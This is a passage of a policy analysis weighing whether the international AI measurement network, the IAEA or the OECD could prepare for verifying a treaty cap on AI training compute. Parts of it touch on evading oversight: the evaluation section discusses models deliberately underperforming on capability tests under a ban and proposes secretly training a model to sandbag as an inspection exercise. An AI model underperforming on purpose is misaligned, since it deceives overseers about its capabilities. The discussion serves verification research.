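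The Network took twenty months from its launch to agree on guidance for one of the simplest kinds of evaluation. That supports the case for starting early, because a verification body that began from nothing would face the same negotiation under much more pressure. It also suggests that ten governments with no secretariat would be slow to agree on anything harder.

### Testing a model and finding one

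An evaluator tests the model it is given, but an inspector also has to establish that it is the right model and that there is no other. Suppose one of the two states under the 10^27 cap hands over a model trained with half the permitted operations and hides another trained with twice the limit. An institute could test the first model perfectly and find nothing wrong. Inspectors would need chip counts, power records, job logs and interviews with staff to discover the second, and the Network's joint tests and guidance cover none of these.

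Evaluation and inspection also differ in how much the other side cooperates. When the American and Singaporean scores disagreed, the two teams examined their code together and found the mistake. A state that has broken a treaty has an incentive to prolong such a disagreement. Evaluators can learn to work despite an uncooperative host, but not by testing models that anyone can download.

An inspectorate would also have to interpret test results differently. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Failure suggests safety only if the developer wanted the model to perform as well as it could. Under a ban, the developer benefits when the model fails, so inspectors would have to rule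 out deliberate underperformance before treating a failure as reassuring.

The Network has done more on methods than on the other three needs, but almost all of that work applies to capability rules. The joint tests have produced working procedures and a useful list of mistakes. The February consensus sets out what a report should contain, and the July guidance could become a chapter of an inspector's manual. This work would help only slightly with a compute cap, for example when inspectors need to know whether a declared model is as capable as its declared training run would suggest.

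The joint tests have given specialists in ten jurisdictions experience of working together, and the July guidance could help train new evaluators. Some of the institutes' expertise, especially in machine learning and computer security, would be useful for workload verification. But the institutes would have to hire people who know chips and data centres, and teach their evaluators to work with a host who may be lying.

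The Network has done less on access arrangements that protect secrets. The first two tests used downloadable models, so they involved no confidential material from a developer. The consensus left the question of disclosure open. Canada's institute has since argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about their methods while withholding sensitive material such as test questions on biological weapons. That would help protect the inspectors' secrets, but protecting the developer's is harder. The British institute's pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined is closer to what an inspectorate would need, although it is one institute's project.

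None of the Network's outputs provides legal authority. The European Union's AI Office has its own powers, but they come from EU law and apply only within the EU's jurisdiction.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The main proposal to give the institutes a treaty role comes from Scholefield and colleagues. Two of the three authors work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. All three reviewed proposals for international AI agreements made since 2023, then outlined their own treaty in March 2025.

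Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which the institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it as the technology changed. A developer training a model above the threshold would have to let public auditors, normally from the institutes, examine the model's inner workings at intervals during training. The institutes could also require a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are below an agreed level. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the states in the treaty would have to make the developer pause training. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models. Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if the United States and China both joined.

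Private companies would do some of the work. Accredited firms would audit developers' security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. To check that states were complying, Scholefield and colleagues propose combining customs and financial records, satellite images, energy data and on-site inspections. They suggest an international institution might carry out the inspections, to reduce suspicion between states. So even in a proposal that gives the institutes great power over AI development, they would set rules and audit, and another institution might run the inspectorate.

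That division of labour is sensible, but one problem with the auditing role is that the institutes would be making political decisions. Adan and colleagues think the Network should not decide how much risk is acceptable, because that depends more on values than on evidence. Scholefield and colleagues would have the institutes make this judgment and stop a company's work if they find the risk too high. Governments could reduce the conflict by writing the acceptable level of risk into the treaty and leaving the institutes to measure the risk, if anyone can measure it well enough.

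It is doubtful that the network could become the core of an inspectorate at present. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations cannot give complete confidence that a model is safe, and quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet serve as certification. An institute may therefore have to decide on weak evidence whether to stop a model or allow it. The treaty would need a rule for these cases, such as putting the burden of proof on the developer.

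The most serious problem is who would examine whose models. Scholefield and colleagues cite work by Marta Ziosi and others at Oxford, who think institutes may be able to run the most sensitive evaluations only on models developed in their own jurisdiction. The institutes would then have to accept one another's results. This could work well between Britain and Canada, but American and Chinese institutes would each be clearing their own country's models, and each government would be relying on its rival's word. Common test methods would make the results easier to compare, but they would not show that either institute had tested the right model.

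### What happened to the 2024 recommendations

The papers by CSIS and by Adan and colleagues date from the weeks before the launch, when members could still have given the Network almost any structure. Neither proposed an inspectorate. Their advice is useful because it shows which kinds of commitment governments were willing to make.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Made by | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
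| Choose a few priorities and develop common testing methods | CSIS; Adan and colleagues | Largely followed, through four areas of work, three joint tests and one guidance document |
| Meet about every six months | CSIS | Largely followed, with meetings in San Francisco, Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul five to eight months apart |
| Use each member's strengths | CSIS | Followed in the third test, where Singapore led on fraud and leaks and Britain on cybersecurity |
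| Have the United States lead | CSIS | Partly followed; the United States hosted two of the four meetings, but Britain became coordinator |
| Build agreement on companies' safety frameworks | Adan and colleagues | Not among the 2026 consensus points |
| Set up a small secretariat with joint funding | Adan and colleagues | Members chose a national coordinator instead |
| Open the Network to more countries | CSIS; Adan and colleagues | Not followed; the ten members are the same |

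Governments mostly took the advice they could carry out with existing staff and budgets, but did not turn the Network into an organisation with its own money, officials and rules for admitting members, as they had also been advised. They may have been right, since the light structure let technical staff start work before the launch meeting. But an inspectorate needs its own money, officials and membership rules, and after two years there is little sign that the Network is developing them on its own.

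### Loyalties, access and China

The new name drops the word "safety", which could suggest that the members have lost interest in the dangers a treaty would address. The British government attributed the change to evolving priorities and the need for measurement to keep pace with the technology. The new name is reasonable, since inspectors also measure things, and governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to test it. The change in the members' work matters more. In 2024 they wanted to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, whereas the 2026 guidance is meant to help outside evaluators support the adoption of advanced AI and leaves tests of safeguards for later.

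Access to unreleased models is also largely voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed the American and British institutes to test models before release in 2024. Adan and colleagues thought that companies cooperated partly because they were based in those countries, whose governments could put pressure on them, which the Network cannot do. They also advised against sharing unreleased models across the whole Network, because a leak could help a rival state or company. A treaty could replace the voluntary agreements with legal duties, but until then companies can refuse an institute that wants to practise unannounced or unwelcome inspections.

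Each institute also works for its own government. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and that its participation aims to counter authoritarian influence. Chinese officials could hardly regard an inspectorate that grew out of such a group as neutral.

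National loyalty would matter less in a treaty between two states, where each side normally inspects the other. CAISI could supply the American inspectors for AI models, and a Chinese organisation could supply the Chinese inspectors. The Network as a whole would have no obvious role. In a treaty with many parties, the staff would have to move to an independent secretariat, which the Network does not have.

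China's absence is the hardest objection to answer, because China is one of the two countries a treaty would most need. It had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, but they cite research that identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. These include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank within the industry ministry. Adan and colleagues suggested that such organisations could join particular projects as observers, or that China could become a non-voting associate member. Britain had similarly included Chinese officials in some of the meetings at its 2023 AI summit.

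Observer status would not give Beijing a say in the rules, so it would not make the Network acceptable as an inspectorate, but it could still produce methods that both sides had tested. The Network's first joint test needed only a downloadable model, public questions and a willingness to compare code, so a Chinese team could join a similar test without either side revealing a secret. To make the test more like an inspection, one team could secretly train an open model to underperform, and the others could try to work out its true capabilities. If they failed or disagreed, governments would learn that a capability ban might be hard to verify before they signed one.

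## Could the International Atomic Energy Agency take on AI?

Unlike the Network, the IAEA has inspectors who are used to entering other countries' facilities, and it has both the United States and China as members. It promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. People who want international control of advanced AI often ask for "an IAEA for AI", but they use the phrase for three different proposals, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

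### Three proposals under one name

The usual proposal is a new organisation that copies the agency's design. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among those who have looked to the agency as a model. Støre probably also had a new organisation in mind when he made his comparison at the launch of the Call, since the Call asks governments to explore creating an institution.

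Miles Brundage, who worked on both of the 2025 verification reports, also supports creating a copy of the agency for AI. His *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* picks out two features worth copying, access and credibility. Access would mean that inspectors know where the biggest data centres are, make sure that nobody removes chips or smuggles out a model's parameters, and audit the systems trained there. Credibility would come from strict procedures and a highly international staff that almost every government trusted to stick to the facts.

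In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) uses the agency as a more general precedent. He complains that the UN has written a great deal about AI's effects on society but has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Governments dealt with the same problem for nuclear material when they created the agency in 1957, and he thinks they could do the same for AI.

A second proposal would give the existing agency a legal mandate to inspect AI. Neither Brundage nor Wasil asks for this, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against it. The third and most modest proposal is for the agency to train and advise the people who build a new body. The agency would then be a predecessor in the sense used so far, but not the inspectorate. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) could almost serve as a syllabus for this training, though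 Krawec does not propose that the agency teach it.

### What the Statute allows

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, opened for signature in October 1956. Article III.A.5 gives the agency two safeguards powers. The agency may check that materials, equipment and information it has supplied do not further any military purpose. It may also apply safeguards to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" if the parties ask, or to a state's activities "in the field of atomic energy" if that state asks. Because of this second power, the Non-Proliferation Treaty could assign the agency a major new task without a change to the Statute.

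An AI treaty almost certainly could not count as one of those multilateral arrangements, even though the words "in the field of atomic energy" appear beside the state's activities and not beside the arrangements. The agency's stated objectives concern atomic energy alone, and Article XII, which lists the inspectors' rights, has them account for uranium, plutonium and similar materials. The agency's Board of Governors can add substances to the list of "source material", but a computer chip is hardly a plausible addition. Safeguards are also the wrong test for AI, because they check whether something furthers a military purpose, whereas a cap on training runs would also bind a company that only wanted to build a better chatbot.

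The agency would therefore have to amend its Statute before it could inspect AI. Under Article XVIII, any member can propose an amendment, and the Director General must circulate the text at least 90 days before the General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, considers it. After the Board comments, two-thirds of the members present and voting must approve the amendment. Two-thirds of all members, or roughly 120 of about 180, must then accept it through their own constitutional procedures.

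No single government, including the United States or China, can veto an amendment. Once in force, an amendment binds every member, but a member unwilling to accept it may leave the agency. An AI amendment could therefore lead to the departure of a member whose nuclear cooperation the agency needs. Governments also have little experience using the procedure for anything ambitious. The three amendments listed in the IAEA's printed edition of the Statute, from 1963, 1973 and 1989, all changed the rules on who sits on the Board.

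The agency's Statute is a useful model for an AI verification body. Article XII gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded items. The host government may send escorts, provided they do not delay or impede the inspectors' work. A similar clause for compute could cover site visits, job logs and interviews with engineers. Article XII slightly overstates the agency's access, however, which in practice also depends on the separate agreements each state has signed. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* gives the example of the Model Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places that an ordinary safeguards agreement does not cover.

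### Which safeguards tools carry over

Krawec examined 24 tools that the agency uses to judge a state's nuclear programme. The tools draw on three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news reports and tips from other governments. Analysts compare the streams, so a state that wants to cheat has to make several independent sources agree.

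For each tool, Krawec looked for a counterpart in AI, both for compute and for model development. She then considered how complex the counterpart would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want to use it, and whether they could introduce it within about a year. She examined three tools in detail and rated one high, one medium and one low.

The high rating went to a database of public information. The agency's software searches the web for keywords and collects news, scientific papers, company announcements, social media posts and video. It adds new items twice a day, tags each by country, facility and stage of nuclear production, and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts, each responsible for a group of countries, then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming entries, discarding them or correcting the tags.

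The method transfers to AI almost unchanged because it doesn't depend on measuring anything nuclear. An AI version could gather model releases, patents, research papers and chip shipping records. Building it would not require any government's permission, and Krawec thinks an independent research group could do it with proper funding. Under the two-state cap, a planning application or an unusually large electricity contract might lead inspectors to an undeclared data centre.

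It would be weakest against a secret government project, which would not publicize its work. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, also warns of fake information made with AI, including doctored satellite images. A state that wanted to send inspectors to the wrong place could easily plant such fakes in a public database.

Voluntary reporting received the medium rating. States can tell the agency more than their agreements require, such as details of uranium ore shipments, and can report every month or quarter instead of once a year. In Krawec's version for AI, companies would report instead. They already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add incident reports or the results of outside audits. Moving from states to companies is a large change, because a company can stop when reporting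 becomes embarrassing. Krawec suggests the threat of legislation might keep companies reporting.

Krawec gave the low rating to the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear facility itemises all its material by type, quantity, form and location. Her equivalent for AI is a confidential list of the chips, servers, memory and network equipment in a data centre. She rated it low because nobody has the authority to demand it. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a chip register, but they assumed that governments were acting urgently, while Krawec was looking for steps that people could take now. A treaty would create the missing authority, so her rating is a poor reason for a predecessor to neglect inventories.

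A more serious difficulty appears when inspectors try to use an inventory as the agency does. In nuclear safeguards, the listing feeds into material accounting, which rests on a simple sum:

*expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments*

Inspectors can check a plant's uranium with simple arithmetic because uranium does not vanish or multiply. If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms, receives 300 and ships 250, it should have 1,050. If inspectors measure 1,046, the operator has to explain the missing 4 kilograms, which could be measurement error or theft.

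The same rule applies to chips, which are easier to count than powders and gases. A data centre that starts with 100,000 chips, receives 8,000 and scraps 3,000 should have 105,000. But the cap limits calculations, and a chip looks the same whether it has spent six months training a forbidden model or answering customers. Models are even harder to track, because someone can steal a copy of the parameters and leave the original in place, so the inventory would still balance. Material accounting therefore works for the hardware but not for what it produces, which is why inspectors need the logs, sensors and repeated calculations of workload verification.

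Seals and cameras fall somewhere in between. The IAEA verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, and it uses cameras to monitor places such as stores of spent reactor fuel. Spent fuel can lie still for years, so any movement needs an explanation. A working data centre is much busier, because technicians open its cabinets to replace failed parts. If every cabinet were sealed, inspectors would soon learn from a broken seal only that someone had done maintenance. Seals would work better on things that should stay put, such as chips that a state has put into storage, or the network equipment that keeps groups of chips apart under Scher and Thiergart's proposal for slow connections.

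Other nuclear methods have no useful counterpart in AI verification. The agency's laboratories analyse environmental samples, often dust wiped from surfaces, for tiny traces of nuclear material that reveal past work, but a training run leaves no comparable physical traces.

### Inspectors, confidentiality and members

The strongest argument for the agency is its staff. By its own figures from about 2021, its Department of Safeguards had around 870 staff from nearly 100 countries, including a core of about 275 inspectors who regularly went into the field. The inspectors know how to work with escorts who don't want them there, keep evidence secure and write findings that a hostile government will search for flaws. The Network's evaluators have no experience of this work, and an engineer could not learn it from a manual in the weeks after a treaty.

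Article VII of the agency's Statute forbids staff from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn at work, and from taking instructions from any government. States can send declarations to the agency without publishing them, and Krawec thinks AI developers would be more willing to report their hardware if their reports also stayed unpublished. A rule against disclosure would not be enough to protect code and model parameters, which are so valuable that a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit an inspector, but the agency's rules would still be a better starting point than anything the Network has.

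The third advantage is broad membership. Accascina asks why Britain and the United States should have the assurance that comes from testing the leading models while the other 191 countries do not. Nuclear safeguards give countries with no nuclear industry information they could not collect themselves. A body that included nearly every country could do the same for AI, whereas countries outside a ten-member body would have to take its results on trust.

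The United States and China are members of the agency, but it has little power to insist on inspecting them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, accept them only at civilian sites they choose to offer. The agency's hardest inspections have therefore taken place in other countries. An AI treaty would shift the hardest inspections to the United States and China, where most large training runs happen.

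Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer the OPCW as a model, but they think arms control is a poor guide to AI in one respect, which may favour the agency. They point out that sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Enriched uranium is more like the chips, since it can fuel a power station or, at higher enrichment, a bomb. The agency has spent decades checking a technology that governments want to keep using.

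Brundage thinks inspectors could track the supply of chips far more easily than that of nuclear material. A single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines used to make them, while nine countries have nuclear weapons. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets two suppliers against nine owners of the finished product. Having so few suppliers also offers little help with chips already in use.

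### Expertise, workload and Iran

The agency mainly uses AI rather than inspecting it. According to the Oak Ridge abstract, it uses machine learning to search satellite images and scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Participants at an agency workshop discussed how to validate systems whose reasoning nobody can fully explain, and the IAEA's *AI for Nuclear Verification* warns in its summary that rules for governing AI can quickly become outdated. Some of the agency's specialists must therefore understand machine learning quite well. Determining whether 100,000 chips trained one model or forty would take much more expertise, however, and the agency would have to recruit people who have it while paying far less than the industry does.

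The IAEA's inspectors also already have a heavy workload. In about 2021, there were nearly five facilities for each field inspector. More than 60 reactors are under construction, and Rafael Grossi, the Director General, expects that nuclear capacity could more than triple by 2060, according to Boston 25 News' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*. The inspectors' department is also seeking resources for its existing work, including replacement laboratory instruments and better surveillance cameras, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*. The Statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. Governments could pay for a separate AI department, but it would still share a Director General and a Board with the people dealing with Iran.

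Iran is the clearest example of the political conflicts the agency might bring with it. Before Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Grossi had repeatedly said he could not be sure the country's enrichment programme was entirely peaceful. Iran accused him of giving Israel an excuse to attack, according to The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026). Its parliament then suspended cooperation, and the inspection team left the country, as NEI Magazine reported. Grossi has since received threats from Iranian officials and round-the-clock protection from Austrian intelligence, according to Dialogue Earth.

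A year later, the inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. In RIA Novosti's *Рафаэль Гросси* (2026), an interview published in July, Grossi said that the agency already had a formal right of access, but that in practice access depended on talks between the United States and Iran, to which the agency was not a party. He hoped the inspectors would be back within weeks. They were still waiting that autumn, when he presented his annual report to the UN General Assembly and called on the parties to return to negotiations, as Boston 25 News reported.

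In the meantime, the agency has been monitoring the sites with commercial satellite images. Grossi said these showed no major movement of material, so the uranium was probably still there, although only an inspection could confirm it. Satellite images would be a much poorer substitute for inspection at a data centre, where a state could spend the year training a forbidden model without moving anything.

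Other governments have joined the quarrel. Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, complained that the agency and Western countries had forgotten the agency's principles for nuclear safety in wartime when Iran was bombed. In Kommersant's *«Я всегда стараюсь относиться ко всем вопросам максимально беспристрастно»*, Grossi denied that this had discredited the principles, and said that the agency always tried to avoid double standards. Ulyanov's complaint may be unfair, but it shows that if the agency also inspected data centres, some governments would already be hostile to it because of its other work. A dispute over a training run could also make a government less willing to admit nuclear inspectors.

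Brundage and Wasil draw a different lesson from Iran, which is that inspectors can establish the facts but don't decide what is done about them. This applies to a copy of the agency as much as to the agency itself. Brundage thinks nobody seriously doubted the agency's main findings, but the war still happened. Wasil describes how whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret programme, the agency inspected it and reported to the UN Security Council, and sanctions eventually led to a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States withdrew two years later.

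The Statute gives the agency a few penalties of its own. The Board can cut off technical help, recall materials that the agency has supplied and recommend that members suspend an offender's privileges. These penalties matter most to a country that wants something from the agency. An AI body with the same design would need something to offer and later withhold, and the United States and China would be hard to tempt because they build the leading models themselves.

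Brundage also expects an AI inspectorate to struggle with what he calls the last mile. Nuclear inspectors can detect large-scale enrichment more easily than a decision to build a bomb. AI inspectors might track the ten largest data centres but lose sight of the next thousand, or fail to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, which would have left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or less, although he stresses that nobody knows yet.

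Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, is more pessimistic. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he called verification of a comprehensive ban practically impossible and said this made a new body like the agency unlikely. He argued that states will keep their most advanced work secret, and that the technology has countless users, spreads quickly and can be built into many kinds of systems. This is a good argument against trying to control everyone who uses AI, but a much weaker one against a cap on the largest training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips in buildings that inspectors can visit. His point about secrecy still applies to such a cap, and secrecy would be a problem for any inspectorate, whether or not it resembled the agency.

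### What Grossi has said

Grossi sounds unenthusiastic. In July 2026, he said it was almost impossible to grasp everything happening in Russian, Chinese and American AI, and asked how anyone could put it all in one bag and pretend to manage it, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Гросси сомневается в возможности глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026). His words sound more like doubt that global control could work than opposition to it, though the headline of RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) presented them as opposition.

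He still wanted some oversight, through a practical approach with some common criteria. He thought it very important to obtain certain minimum guarantees from the leading companies, working with them as the agency works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. Some advocates of an AI agency want something quite similar, but he did not offer his own organisation for the job.

His other public remarks on AI have mostly concerned electricity. When he opened the agency's General Conference in September, he discussed nuclear power for data centres, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026). The agency held its first symposium on AI and nuclear energy the previous December.

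Grossi may have had reasons to be cautious. In May he was one of five candidates for UN Secretary-General, and a candidate gains little by proposing controls that might lead a permanent member of the Security Council to veto him. Another Director General could take a different view, but members would struggle to get an amendment through the agency while its head doubted that anyone could do the work.

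### Training and advice without an amendment

The agency could probably help a new body in small ways under its present Statute. Articles III.A.3 and III.A.4 let it encourage the exchange of information and the training of experts, but only on peaceful uses of atomic energy. That rules out a course on inspecting data centres, but nothing in those articles stops a government from nominating a chip-security engineer for a course on nuclear safeguards, which they do allow. The engineer would learn how inspectors plan a visit, choose samples, check seals and resolve discrepancies, and could adapt the methods at home.

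Workshops on the agency's own use of AI are legally safer. The agency needs to know when it can rely on software that picks out suspicious images, and evaluators from the AI institutes test that kind of reliability. In return, the evaluators could learn how inspectors treat evidence that a state may have faked.

A formal partnership would take longer. Article XVI lets the Board, with the General Conference's approval, make agreements with organisations whose work relates to the agency's. An AI verification body might qualify because it too would carry out inspections, though a reluctant member could dispute this. The agency would also need an organisation to sign with. The Network is not a legal entity, so the first organisation able to sign might be the preparatory commission of an AI treaty, and by then much of the value of starting early would be lost.

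The quickest way to obtain the agency's experience may be to hire people who have left it. A government or foundation could pay a few former inspectors to run a mock inspection at a volunteer company's data centre, where staff would be instructed to hide a training run. The former inspectors would have to keep the agency's secrets, but they could teach others how to inspect without revealing what they saw in any particular country. They would also need engineers to read the logs, because a career in nuclear inspection doesn't prepare them to do that.

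## Could the OECD house the preparatory work?

The OECD's staff in Paris specialise in getting governments and companies to describe what they do in the same terms, so that others can compare the answers. A verification body would need that skill as soon as the first declarations arrived. The OECD lacks the Network's model testers and the IAEA's inspectors, but it and its forerunner have housed bodies that check on states, one of which had the power to send inspectors into nuclear plants.

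### Definitions, principles and incidents

In 2019, the OECD's members adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI, a set of principles that other governments can also sign. The OECD defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A treaty could borrow this wording, but the definition also covers spam filters, not just frontier models. The two-state cap would need narrower definitions that specify, for example, whether a developer that trains a model, stops for a month and resumes with new data has carried out one training run or two.

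The OECD also runs an incident monitor, which collects news reports of harm involving AI systems. It resembles the database of public information that Krawec rated highly and, like that database, is weak at detecting secret projects.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD's nearest equivalent to a system of declarations is the Hiroshima AI reporting framework, which originated with the G7 group of large industrial democracies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In March 2024, it asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether organisations were applying the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The framework opened on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

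Organisations take part by answering a questionnaire, which the OECD publishes. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) studied the first version, which had 39 questions in seven sections, covering risk evaluation, security, transparency, internal governance, the labelling of AI content, safety research and benefits to society. To take part, an organisation had to be based in an OECD country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI (which the OECD has since absorbed), or in a country that had signed the OECD's recommendation. Chinese developers met none of these conditions.

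By the end of November 2026, the OECD listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from October and November 2026. About sixteen organisations had reported in both years, so roughly 44 had taken part in all. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, a South Korean preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro. None was Chinese. More than 50 organisations, including Mistral, pledged to report when the OECD (2026) launched a second version in May, but Mistral was not yet on the list.

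The OECD says it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the answers before publication, and it makes each organisation responsible for its own accuracy. Bogen and colleagues found most answers too general to verify. Many questions covered whether an organisation did something but not how. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans, and few gave measurements such as error rates. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and some covered a whole company while others mixed company policy with details of particular models. Bogen and colleagues want each report to state which parts an outside auditor has reviewed, who the auditor was and what they found.

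Under the cap, a state's treaty declaration would also have to give figures, such as the number of chips at a site and the number of operations used in a training run, but none of the framework's seven sections covers either. The OECD publishes every report in full, so it tells organisations to leave out anything confidential. An inspectorate would need those details and would have to keep them secret.

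Still, a treaty form could borrow one idea from the second version, which has different questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or use AI systems. A verification body would similarly have to ask a cloud company about its chips and a developer about its training runs, then check whether the two accounts agree.

### What people want the OECD to do

No prominent proposal would have the OECD inspect data centres or develop methods for inspecting them. Most proposals for a larger OECD role in AI focus on scientific assessment.

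In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) looked for a permanent host for an annual report on advanced AI. They rated the OECD strong on competence, citing its long record of technical reports, but mixed on independence, ability to withstand political disputes, and global inclusiveness. The OECD was arguably a more reliable choice than the Network, whose structure was still unclear. But the annual report would only summarise existing research, so its host would not need to test models or visit sites.

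The OECD's own ambitions appear similar. When a United Nations advisory body listed functions for international AI governance, the OECD (2024) commented on what it could contribute, starting with scientific assessment. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 47 proposals for new AI bodies, places the OECD among organisations that build political consensus and set norms.

Another group of proposals borrows from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the OECD hosts. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify whether each country's regulation of civilian AI met international standards. Other states could then stop exporting specialised chips to countries without a certificate. SCSP, an American technology policy group, suggests that countries review one another's AI regulators. Shankar recommends the same model for the Hiroshima Process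 in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*. All three proposals would usefully check how governments regulate AI, but they leave open who would count the chips.

The case for the OECD as a predecessor therefore rests less on what anyone has proposed than on what it has hosted before.

### The Financial Action Task Force

Governments set up the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, and later extended its remit to the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. The *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019) states that it creates no legal rights or obligations, but members still commit to apply common standards, undergo peer review and let the FATF publish the results.

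Reviewers first check whether a country has the necessary laws, and then how well those laws work. A country might, for example, require banks to report suspicious payments but never punish those that don't. The reviewers visit the country and interview officials and firms. If they find serious gaps, the FATF can identify the country as a risk and coordinate action to protect the financial system. Foreign banks may then become wary of dealing with the country, so a bad review can cost the country money even though the standards are not law.

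The OECD provides the FATF's secretariat, which sits at OECD headquarters in Paris. But the secretariat takes its instructions from the FATF's president, and the FATF's members pay for it. According to the FATF, the secretariat is independent of the OECD and dates from 1992, three years after governments created the task force.

The FATF and the OECD also have different members. The FATF's 2019 mandate lists 36 countries and territories and two regional organisations. Nine of the 36 were outside the OECD, including China, India, Brazil and Russia. The FATF suspended Russia in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine. The United States and China already belong to the FATF, which the OECD hosts and which reviews them both.

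The FATF's plenary, in which all members sit, decides by consensus. That rule would be dangerous for an AI verification body to copy, because a state suspected of exceeding the cap might be able to hold up the finding against it.

### The nuclear security control of 1957

The second precedent had much stronger powers. The OECD's forerunner, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, set up a European Nuclear Energy Agency to promote joint work on nuclear power. Seventeen governments signed a separate treaty on 20 December 1957 to make sure this work did not "further any military purpose". The treaty took effect on 22 July 1959.

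Under the OECD's *Convention on the Establishment of a Security Control* (1957), a Control Bureau with one representative from each government in the treaty issued a warrant naming the facilities to be inspected. The host government was told that inspectors were coming, but not which facilities they would visit. The inspectors had the same right of access to places, data and staff as the IAEA's Statute gives IAEA inspectors. If inspectors met resistance at a plant, the Bureau could ask the president of a special tribunal for another warrant, and he had to decide within three days.

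If a plant broke the rules and did not fix the violation, the agency could stop supplying it or demand its materials back. Either step required a two-thirds vote, not counting the representative of the country concerned. Operators could appeal to the tribunal and seek compensation for exceptional damage from an inspection. Inspectors who revealed what they had learned could be prosecuted in any country that was party to the treaty.

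Much of this would suit data centres. The rule on advance notice is particularly good, because an owner who does not know which site the inspectors will choose has less chance to bring in chips from elsewhere before they check serial numbers. The voting rule is also clearly better than consensus, because it would prevent the accused state from vetoing a penalty.

The control had little to inspect, however. It covered only joint projects, whatever the agency supplied, and anything else that governments volunteered. During the negotiations, officials had considered covering national plants too, but thought this would require a very heavy system of control inside each one. The agency's early projects included the Halden reactor in Norway, the Dragon reactor in England and Eurochemic, a plant in Belgium for reprocessing spent fuel. Thirteen governments had founded Eurochemic in the same month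 they signed the treaty, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Eurochemic* (2019). But Belgium also belonged to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, and the treaty left inspections in Euratom countries to Euratom. The agency's first period of joint projects was over by the late 1960s, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's history.

On 14 October 1976, the agency's Steering Committee suspended the inspection rules until further notice. The OECD's 2018 edition of the treaty still lists them as suspended. The note recording the suspension gives no reason, but the most likely one is duplication. Euratom and the IAEA took over the control work, each in the countries it was responsible for, so a third set of inspectors had almost nothing left to do.

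This history weakens the claim that an economic organisation cannot house an inspectorate, because the inspectors were to be the organisation's own staff. But governments had to give them their powers in a separate treaty, and the OECD could not send anyone into a data centre today under its ordinary mandate. The control system was also not much of a predecessor, because Euratom and the IAEA were building their own systems at the same time.

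### A host that China has not joined

The obvious objection is that China is not a member of the OECD. It is a "key partner", which gives it no vote. Pouget and colleagues thought it unlikely that China could join the OECD's work as an equal, and noted that the OECD's reputation as a club of rich nations has sometimes hurt attempts to broaden that work.

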